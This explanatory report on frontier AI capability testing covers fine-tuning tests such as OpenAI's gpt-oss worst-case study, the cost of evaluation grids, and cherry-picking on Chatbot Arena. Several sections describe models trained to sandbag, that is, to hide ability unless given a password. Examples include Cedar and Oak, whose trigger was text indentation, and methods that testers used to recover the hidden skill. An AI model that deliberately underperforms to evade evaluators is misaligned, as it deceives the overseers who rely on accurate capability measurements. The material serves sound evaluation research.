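Testers can't be sure they have reached that point without paying for runs beyond it, and a curve that flattens may rise again. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which would help if the forecasts proved reliable. The minimum will also change with each model. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while most of their successors kept improving at larger budgets, so a limit chosen for the older models would have stopped most of the newer ones while they were still improving.

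## Fine-tuning runs: OpenAI's worst-case tests and models that hide ability

Unlike changing the prompt, scaffold or token budget, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Each run therefore creates a new model that the tester has to evaluate across the rest of the grid. Suppose she tries three sets of training data, three learning rates (how strongly each example changes the weights) and two lengths of training, and repeats each combination with three random seeds. This produces 54 new models. Nine settings with two options each give 512 specifications, so testing every new model under every specification fills 27,648 cells.

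She can save some work by keeping copies of the model at intervals during a long run and scoring each one, much as she can read the score at every smaller token budget from one long attempt. But scores can fall during training, because training may damage skills as well as build them. Choosing the copy with the best score also makes it more likely that the result is high by chance.

Runs with the same settings can end very differently. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to underperform, then tried to recover its ability by fine-tuning it on four correct answers. Over five trials, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Four trials near 91% and one near 19% would produce those figures, and 19% is close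 to the model's score of about 18% before training. A tester who ran only one trial could have concluded that fine-tuning doesn't work. With sixteen correct answers, the average was 92% and the standard deviation was one point.

### Who can fine-tune

Many outside testers can't run any of this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to words. White-box access gives testers access to the whole model and allows fine-tuning. Outside testers often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

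Developers have a security reason for not giving testers more access. A tester who can fine-tune a model may learn what harm it can do and how to get around its safeguards, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risk with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that allow deeper tests without exposing the weights, although some of the privacy tools are still too slow for large models.

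Whether the grid should include fine-tuning depends on who will have the model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, so a test of one needs to include fine-tuning. A test of a closed product can arguably leave it out, because an attacker would have to steal the weights or use a training service that the developer offers.

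### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. The researchers trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

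OpenAI compared the ordinary model with a version that no longer refused requests and versions trained for each field. In biology, they also varied whether the model could browse the web. In cybersecurity, they tried supervised fine-tuning (training on worked solutions), a scaffold that chose the best of several next steps, and more attempts per task. None of these additions raised the score by more than four percentage points. By extrapolation, the model would have needed 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges.

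The cybersecurity test kept tuning separate from scoring, as the International Network later recommended. The team trained on 264 easier or uncategorised challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop, and saved the professional-level challenges for the final score. The separation was looser in biology. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so the team added training data for that skill. The team made this choice after seeing results, but it raises the score, which is the cautious direction for a worst-case estimate.

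OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", its capability threshold for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. In outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. Its score on the professional hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

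The one-point lead over o3 depended on which version of gpt-oss OpenAI tested. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for the released version and puts o3 first on the same benchmark.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also decided that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

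The models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss changed while it was working on the biology question. At first the main one was DeepSeek's, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed in SecureBio's tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Adding them was reasonable, since attackers could download them too, but the answer to OpenAI's question partly depended on including them.

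Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison understates what those models could do at worst. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was, which supports the finding that gpt-oss added little. The comparison doesn't establish the absolute risk. Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each were only slightly better than the last. They also list reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss itself, including small training sets, simple scaffolds and the removal of some hazardous knowledge from its original training data.

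The paper gives only high-level details of the training, which limits what attackers can learn from it. It doesn't report the number of training steps, the learning rates or how many runs the team tried, so readers can't tell whether the published model was the best of three or of thirty. The confidence intervals come from resampling test results, so they don't include the variation between training runs.

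OpenAI did show METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang unpublished details and an early draft, and it answered their questions for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked highly urgent. It declined others, including one to try the stronger best-of-several scaffold on every benchmark. Confidential review like this at least lets outsiders question training choices that might be unsafe to publish.

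### Low scores in every cell

Wallace and colleagues were looking for ability that an attacker could add. A model may also have ability that it doesn't show, for example because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. A developer could get low scores by choosing weak settings, but a sandbagging model can score low even with good ones. If it holds back under every prompt in a grid, its scores will be consistently low, but that is no better evidence of inability than consistently low scores from weak scaffolds.

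To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password reveals how much ability the model is hiding, so researchers can calculate the share that another method recovers:

R = (e − l) / (p − l)

Here l is the locked model's score without the password, p is its score with the password, and e is its score after elicitation without the password. If l is 20%, p is 60% and e is 50%, the method has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 75%.

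Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. On explaining a mistake in a piece of code, the model fine-tuned on demonstrations still scored far below its score with the password.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from a weaker model, scores levelled off below the password score, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning often worked without demonstrations, but only if the locked model sometimes gave a good answer for the training to strengthen. The model seldom did so on mathematics, and reinforcement learning recovered much less of the hidden ability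 there.

### Two models that hid ability

AISI and its partners then tested whether people could spot such a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of testers five models, two of which hid ability. One, Cedar, imitated a smaller model on many kinds of task, while the other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges.

For the first 160 person-hours, the testers could not train the models. They tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including some that were unlikely to help, such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Cedar improved less than two of the honest models did. The testers classified only one of the five models correctly, and said that only Cedar should be deployed.

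The testers got another 80 hours, during which they could fine-tune. Training Cedar on one correct demonstration of a task raised its score on that task above its score with the password, and they changed their verdict. They kept whichever stage of training scored highest, so some of the gain may be luck. In a later analysis, the same treatment raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, compared with 13 for the password. That makes R about 270%, so the training must have taught Oak something new as well as uncovering the ability it hid.

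A large gain after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability, because one of the honest models gained ten points on GPQA Diamond from a single demonstration. Whether the model was hiding ability may not matter much for a capability threshold, since an attacker who can fine-tune the model gets the higher-scoring model either way.

Fine-tuning on the wrong task can mislead testers. A demonstration from a science test raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks didn't change its hacking score. The testers had rightly suspected Oak of hiding ability after prompting raised that score by eight points, but they dropped the suspicion when the training had no effect. They had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking task.

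If a model hides only some of its abilities, recovering a hidden skill may therefore require demonstrations of that skill, and nobody may be able to provide them for a skill at the limit of human expertise. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade the results, but in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), a version of it modelled on the gpt-oss study failed to recover a hidden skill that supervised training recovered quickly.

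### Comparing the methods

Niyigaba and colleagues compared several methods on four versions of a Mistral model. Two had an ordinary password lock. The other two, called circuit-broken, had further training that also changed their internal activity when the password was missing, which should make the ability harder to recover. The table shows accuracy after each method.

| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
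|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

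The comparison doesn't include the models' scores with the password, so R can't be calculated. Niyigaba and colleagues judge that fine-tuning and noise recovered little of the hidden ability in the two locked models, while adjusting attention heads recovered most of it.

No method produced the highest score on all four models. A fixed protocol using five worked examples would have produced a score of 26.8% for the circuit-broken base model, which scored 60.8% when the researchers wrote the start of its answers. Among models that had only been told to underperform, five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score by 46 points but lowered Mistral-24B's by nine.

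Fine-tuning did worse on the locked models than the earlier studies would suggest, probably because the main comparison used only four demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

The last method in the table is new. Attention heads are the parts of a model that pass information between words. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for heads whose activity became less coordinated with the rest of their group when the model underperformed, and adjusted them. The method requires white-box access and an example of the model answering honestly. For the locked models, they took that example from the runs in which they had written the start of the answer themselves, so the new method partly relied on an older one having some success.

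### Methods missing from the grid

Small differences within a method can matter as much as the choice of method. Niyigaba and colleagues also switched heads off completely, choosing them either by how much their activity changed or by how much coordination they lost. Willow, another model trained to hide ability, scored 36.7% when they chose heads by activity and 86.7% when they chose the same number by coordination. A tester who tried only the activity version would have missed the other 50 points.

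The missing option may even be easy to test. Oak's password was the indentation of the text that described its tools. It underperformed with the usual four spaces but not with two. A grid that varied the indentation would have exposed the 13-point difference without any training, but few testers would think to vary it.

A grid covers only the methods that the evaluators thought of and could run. Its highest score is a lower bound, like the score at a token limit, because another method might raise it. Low scores in every cell show that these methods didn't bring out the ability, and if all of them work through the prompt, they may well fail for the same reason.

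Testers can measure part of this weakness by running the same grid on a password-locked model and reporting R. If the grid recovers only 30% of a known ability, low scores on the model under test are weak evidence that it lacks the ability. A high R offers only limited reassurance, because locked models follow a simple rule set by their trainers, and Taylor and colleagues warn that they may be easier to unlock than a model that hides ability without being deliberately trained to. However, such a model might have to reason about when and how to underperform, and a tester who can read that reasoning could detect this.

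## What a full grid costs, and what a smaller one can recover

Suppose a tester tries every combination of six prompts, four scaffolds, three temperatures, three token budgets and four versions of a model, such as the released version and three fine-tuned ones. That makes a grid of 864 cells. With 100 tasks per cell and five runs of each task, the grid needs 432,000 runs, which would cost $4.32 million at $10 a run.

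AISI paid about $10 on average for its cyber runs at a 50-million-token limit, but many agent runs cost less. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 a run, for the Princeton leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues later analysed. At that price, the 864-cell grid would cost about $795,000. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), an archive of test results in a shared format, lists six agents on a benchmark called CocoaBench at average costs of $0.70 to $2.30 a task. Of the three that used GPT-5.4, the most expensive scored 36.6% and the other two scored 45.1%.

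Individual costs vary widely around these averages. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running one agent through GAIA costs from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model, scaffold and token budget. On Online Mind2Web, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. A tester therefore can't estimate the cost of a grid from the price of one cell. The leaderboard's $40,000 also paid for only one run per task in each pairing of model and benchmark. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs per task would raise the total to about $320,000.

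Runs at the largest token budget can also supply the scores at the two smaller ones, so only 288 of the 864 cells need their own runs. These require 144,000 runs and cost $1.44 million. Reducing the cost further means skipping some runs and estimating their results.

### Where the error comes from

Messing, who reanalysed the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, proposes a framework called "total evaluation error" for deciding which runs are worth paying for. It starts with a small pilot that varies several settings at once. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variation in the pilot's scores comes from each source, such as the test items, the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge. The tester uses those estimates to project how precise a larger test would be.

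For a test at one temperature, a simplified version of the projection is

Var = I/N + P/V + J/M + D₁/(NV) + D₂/(NM) + D₃/(VM) + E/(NVMR)

Here Var is the variance of the average score, and its square root is the standard error. The test has N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeats of each combination. I, P and J are the variances due to differences between items, prompts and judges. D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the variances due to interactions between items and prompts, items and judges, and prompts and judges. D₂ is large if the judges disagree about particular items. E is the remaining noise.

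Each error term shrinks only when the tester averages over more of whatever causes it. Doubling the number of items halves I/N but leaves J/M unchanged. Repeating every run reduces only the last term, which is usually small already because its denominator also includes N, V and M.

Messing applied this to AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether a model's responses are safe across 12 categories of hazard. It comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium with which Messing is affiliated. Four models each responded to 36 of the benchmark's prompts, which left 141 responses after Messing dropped three refusals. Three judge models then marked the responses under several wordings of their instructions.

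Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. The interaction between judge and item added 16.7%, and the interaction between judge and prompt added 12.4%. Differences between items in the same hazard category contributed 20.8%, and prompt wording by itself less than 0.5%. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed mostly about borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate.

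Messing projected the standard error and cost of 360 designs. Compared with a baseline of one prompt and one judge, three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full grid of five prompts, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the baseline cost.

The full grid gained so little because it used the same three judges as the smaller design, which left J/M, the largest source of error, unchanged. The extra money went on prompt wordings, which mattered little, and on repeats, whose noise the 141 items had already averaged out. If judges were the only source of error, going from one to three would cut the standard error by 42% (1 − 1/√3), which is most of the improvement that Messing found. The result supports running a pilot before paying for a full grid, but a large grid with more judges might have done much better.

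The best way to spend the money also depends on the test. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance, and all the prompt terms together made up only 2.7%. The projection for MMLU favoured adding questions first, then prompt wordings once the questions ran out. At larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single prompt.

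In an earlier version of the paper, Messing suggested that 30 items, two prompts and three repeats are enough to find the largest source of error. Those 180 calls cost less than a dollar for short questions. At $10 a run they would cost $1,800, a tiny fraction of the cost of the full grid. But a pilot with two scaffolds would give only a very rough estimate of how much scores vary across scaffolds in general, which is probably the figure that people testing agents need most.

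Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the judges share. The projection is about the precision of an average, so a tester could know a grid's average score almost exactly and still know little about its highest score.

### Savings that preserve only the ranking

Hardy and colleagues used similar projections to reduce the cost of the Princeton leaderboard. They put the cost of the full set of nine benchmarks at more than $47,000 and estimate that a balanced allocation of tasks would rank models about as reliably for $19,000. About 14 tasks per benchmark, costing $8,144, would be enough to reach a slightly lower target of 0.71 on their reliability scale. Much of the saving comes from spreading tasks across benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

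*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studied eight agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench results for 101 agents. In Hugging Face's summary of the approach, testers keep only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. This cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 with little change in the ranking. Researchers had cut older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200.

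Neither method suits a capability threshold very well, because the threshold applies to a model's absolute score. Dropping the hardest tasks is especially risky when testing for dangerous abilities, since a model's first success on one of those tasks may be the most important result.

### Estimating the whole distribution from 1% of the runs

A tester who wants the score distribution itself can use PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024). It estimates a model's score under each of 100 or more prompts by testing about 1% of the combinations of prompt and question.

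If 200 runs were instead split evenly across 100 prompts, most of the spread between the prompts' average scores would be luck. Each prompt would get only two questions, so it could score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

PromptEval reduces this problem by fitting one model to all the results together. In the basic version, prompt i has a quality θᵢ, question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

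With a prompt of quality 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. If a prompt does badly on questions that the model also fails under other prompts, part of the low score is attributed to the difficulty of the questions. More advanced versions also use the text of the prompts, so results for one prompt help estimate the scores of similar ones.

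The tester spreads the runs so that each prompt and each question gets roughly the same number. PromptEval then estimates each prompt's score as

score = (share of questions tried × observed average) + (share not tried × predicted average)

and the estimates for all the prompts together form the distribution. When the tester has tried only 1% of the questions, nearly all of each score is a prediction.

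Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks for which they already had the full results. 200 runs made up 0.8% to 1.2% of the total, depending on the benchmark. This was usually enough for the versions that use the prompt's text to estimate the median accurately, but the 5th and 95th percentiles needed more runs. In a separate experiment, they varied the instructions to a judge model in 100 ways. Using about 2% of the runs, a text-based version had an average error of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points across the distribution, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 for simple averaging.

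Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile as the score an expert prompt engineer could achieve. People testing for dangerous abilities want to know something close to this, but it is one of the figures PromptEval estimates least well.

The basic model also assumes that a better prompt is better on every question. That may be a reasonable simplification when the prompts are rewordings of the same instruction, but Hardy and colleagues found signs that scaffolds suit particular tasks. If a scaffold helps with web searches but hurts on coding, a single quality rating can't describe it, so PromptEval may not work as well on a grid of scaffolds.

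### Looking for the highest score

Sampling whole cells at random has the same weakness. Suppose the tester can afford 40 of the 864 cells, at a cost of $200,000. There is roughly a 95% chance that the median of those 40 falls between the 35th and 65th percentiles of the full grid, which is probably close enough for a typical score. But the chance of including any of the best nine cells, the top 1%, is only

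1 − (824 × 823 × … × 816) / (864 × 863 × … × 856) ≈ 35%

To raise it to 95%, the tester would have to run about 245 cells, or 28% of the grid.

The tester can improve her odds if she knows how a setting affects scores. A model's score curve never falls as the token budget grows, for example, so she could draw all 40 cells from the 288 with the largest budget. If the best nine are all among those, her chance of finding at least one rises to about 75%. But the sample would overstate the typical score because it leaves out the smaller budgets.

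A fractional design is a systematic selection of cells, usually made with an orthogonal array. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) defines these arrays for settings with two options each. In the most common kind, any two columns contain every pair of options equally often. The array below tests three settings in four runs instead of eight.

| Run | Prompt | Scaffold | Temperature |
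|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B |
| 2 | A | B | A |
| 3 | B | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B |

To estimate the effect of the scaffold, the tester compares the average of runs 1 and 3 with the average of runs 2 and 4. Each average includes both prompts and both temperatures, so the separate effects of prompt and temperature cancel. The reduction in runs grows quickly with the number of settings. Nine two-option settings produce 512 specifications, and a standard array tests only 12 of them.

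A smaller grid can mislead when settings interact. In the table, the temperature is B exactly when the prompt and scaffold have the same letter. If each scaffold works best with the prompt that shares its letter, temperature B will look better than it is. Such interactions are common in tests of agents. In Starace's grid, for example, Haiku and Gemini did best with different planning scaffolds.

*TCARD* (2026) applies a related design to 15 optional parts of a prompt, such as assigning the model a role or asking it to check its work. Each prompt contains exactly three parts, and the design tests 21 of the 455 possible combinations. Three parts form three pairs, so 21 prompts can cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. The design can suggest which parts help on average, but it leaves at least 42 pairs untested.

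Adaptive search looks for the best cell directly. The tester tries many configurations on a few tasks, then spends most of the remaining runs on those that look promising or are still uncertain. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) gives each configuration an index that rises with its estimated score and uncertainty and falls with the cost of testing it. The next batch of questions goes to the configuration with the highest index. At any point, the search can recommend the configuration with the highest cautious estimate (its estimated score minus one standard deviation).

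On four question-and-answer benchmarks, this method often found a configuration almost as good as the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything. The saving would probably be smaller for agents. In the 864-cell grid, 1% of the runs would average five per cell, far too few to tell most configurations apart.

*AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive search on systems that assign different models to different roles. The search found combinations nearly as good as the best, with 62% to 76% fewer runs than testing every combination. With the same reduction, the 864-cell grid would still cost $1.0 million to $1.6 million.

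Their results also show why searching many configurations can be worthwhile. In one test, a planner model could pass questions to a solver model that had search tools. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model available, scored 31.7% when it filled both roles, because as planner it often answered from memory without consulting the solver. With the small model Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver, the score was 74.3%. A tester choosing a few sensible configurations by hand would probably have left out that pairing.

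The winner's score still needs checking, because a search favours configurations that scored well by luck. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. The winner's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Some of that gap reflects real differences between configurations, because the reference weights all the shortlisted ones almost equally, including weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues also repeatedly chose a winner on some of the questions and scored it on the rest. Those scores averaged 0.7 to 0.9 points below the original winner's.

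| Method | Question it answers | Share of the full cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of cells | What is a typical score, and how much do scores vary? | 5% in the 40-cell example | Usually misses the best cells |
| PromptEval | What would the score be across many prompts? | About 1% | Less accurate for the highest and lowest scores |
| Fractional design | Which settings matter on average? | About 5% in the prompt example | Can mistake an interaction for the effect of one setting |
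| Adaptive search | How high can the score go? | 1–2% on question sets, 24–38% on agent systems | Says little about the rest of the grid |

A tester concerned with a capability threshold could reasonably combine two of these, using a random sample to describe the grid and an adaptive search to look for its highest score, and then rerun the best configuration on held-out tasks. An automated search also eases the conflict between preregistration and elicitation, because the tester can register the list of configurations, the search rule and the budget in advance. The search can then adapt to the results without her changing the plan, though she would still have to depart from it to fix a broken scaffold or add a prompt nobody had thought of.

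### Costs beyond compute

Running time can be as much of a constraint as money. Agents on CocoaBench averaged between 6 and 12 minutes per task. At ten minutes each, 432,000 runs would take 72,000 hours, or six days with 500 runs at once. Runs with very large token budgets take much longer. Outside testers sometimes have less than a week with a model. Developers also have limited time if they want to finish testing before a release, especially if the model changes during testing and earlier results no longer apply.

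Mistakes also become more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent a significant amount running one of their scaffolds when they discovered that it leaked test data, and they had to discard the results. One faulty scaffold in the 864-cell grid would ruin 216 cells, worth $1.08 million. Reading a few dozen transcripts from each scaffold before the main run could catch such a fault at little cost.

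If experts have to mark the answers, their time could easily cost more than the computing. At ten minutes per answer, marking the full grid would take one person about 40 years. Automated graders are much cheaper, but their prices vary. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate research papers, Hugging Face puts the cost of grading at $66 per paper with one OpenAI model and about $830 with another. RAND, a US research organisation, found that its best automated grader did about as well as a small group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost. But RAND also reports average grading errors of 9 to 25 percentage points, larger than many of the differences between prompts that a grid is meant to detect.

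Trials with human participants can't cover a grid. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, needed 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each just to provide a human comparison. A trial of whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task needs new participants for each configuration, because people who have done the task once are no longer novices. With 50 people per cell, 864 cells would require 43,200 participants. The grid can still help by identifying one or two configurations strong enough to be worth a trial.

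Tests of dangerous abilities also produce dangerous material. If a model succeeds in 20% of 432,000 attempts at hacking tasks, the tester has to store 86,400 successful attacks securely, and everyone who checks them needs permission to see them. Hugging Face recommends sharing detailed results so that other groups don't pay for the same runs again, and Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, but testers of dangerous abilities often can't do either. Even a table of scores may be sensitive, because an attacker could use it to find the settings that produced the highest score.

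## Cherry-picking: the 27 private Llama 4 variants and the opposite incentive in danger tests

A tester who runs many configurations can publish only the results that suit them. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo-style scores. AI companies quote these scores when they launch a model, so they have a reason to want high ones.

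*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels shortly before launching Llama 4 in April 2025. It counted ten such models from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard, for a total of 43.

### How private testing worked

LMArena, which runs the site, describes how it tested unreleased models in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*. A company submitted a model, and LMArena entered it in the voting under an anonymous label. Testing continued until the score settled or the company withdrew the model. LMArena then privately gave the company the score and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and removed the model from the site. The leaderboard listed only models that the public could use. A company could therefore test many variants, compare their scores, release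 its favourite and leave no public record of the others.

LMArena's public data left out the private tests, so Singh and colleagues looked for them by collecting 5,864 match-ups from the site between January and March 2025 and asking each model who had made it. If a model consistently named Meta, they counted it as Meta's. This method is approximate. The data also came from the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta may look more unusual than it would have at another time. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of the 27 variants and couldn't measure how much Meta gained. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

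The model Meta listed at launch differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was customised to appeal to human voters. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

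The arithmetic of choosing the best score is the same whether the scores come from different models, as with Meta's variants, or from one model under different settings, as is usually the case in a grid.

### The gain from the best of K scores

Suppose a company tests K equally good variants, and chance alone makes their scores vary. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score falls below x. The best score falls below x only if all K scores do, which has probability F(x)^K if they are independent. Singh and colleagues use this to prove that the best score exceeds an ordinary one, on average, by

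∫ [F(x) − F(x)^K] dx

F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. The gain is therefore positive whenever K is at least two and the scores vary.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain becomes

gain = σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)]

where each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. For K = 27, the median of the largest draw is the x at which F(x)²⁷ = 0.5. That requires F(x) = 0.975, which gives x = 1.95. The mean is slightly higher, at about 2.0, because the largest draw is occasionally very large. The best of 27 equally good variants will thus overstate their quality by about two standard deviations.

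| Number of variants | 2 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The first few variants add the most to the gain. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each company to a small number of private variants, such as three at a time. A limit of three would cut the gain from 2.0 standard deviations to 0.85, but the gain would be larger if the company could test three more the following month.

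They also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, which seems correct. If these are 95% intervals of about ±21 points, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that publishes only the higher score exploits this noise. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, a larger gap than chance would usually produce.

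### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denies giving large companies special treatment. It says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and lets any company submit as many variants as the system can handle. Large labs submit more, it says, because they develop more models. By its count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, including vision models.

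The two sides also disagree about how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but they report about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the simulation draws scores from a normal distribution, and that the result depends on the spread the researchers chose for it. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

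*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that the simulation mixes luck with any real differences in quality between the variants. Helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job, so only the gain from luck is misleading. If true quality varies between variants with standard deviation τ, the best of 27 scores exceeds the average by about 2√(τ² + σ²), and the share of that gain due to luck is σ²/(τ² + σ²). With τ = 10 and σ = 5, the winner scores about 22 points above the average variant, with about 18 points from better quality and 4 from luck.

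According to the same note, the bias disappears as new votes come in. How quickly this happens depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose a variant wins after 3,000 votes and then receives 2,000 more. 60% of the lucky gain remains if the published score pools all 5,000 votes, and none remains if it uses only the new ones.

New votes can't correct for everything a company gains from private testing, because the tests also supply data for training. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of the site's prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the site's data from 0% to 70% of a model's fine-tuning mix. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, the benchmark that Yorke used, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the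 result may not carry over to human votes. But if a model has learned to please the site's voters, new votes from the same kind of people won't reveal that.

Singh and colleagues want the site, now called Arena, to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Arena hasn't adopted this. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, companies can still test several unreleased variants, see the scores in private and withdraw models. Arena labels a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it won't stop until it has published the score. A company that wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, which addresses the problem with Meta's customised version.

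### Human votes, one judge or several

Many benchmarks use AI judges instead of human voters. Messing estimated how this affects the gain from picking the best of 27 variants. The estimates come from resampling 4,676 Arena matches, with a median of 163 per model. The last column shows them projected to 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the live leaderboard.

| Judging method | Gain with 163 matches per model (Elo) | Gain with 3,464 votes per model (Elo) |
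|---|---|---|
| One AI judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
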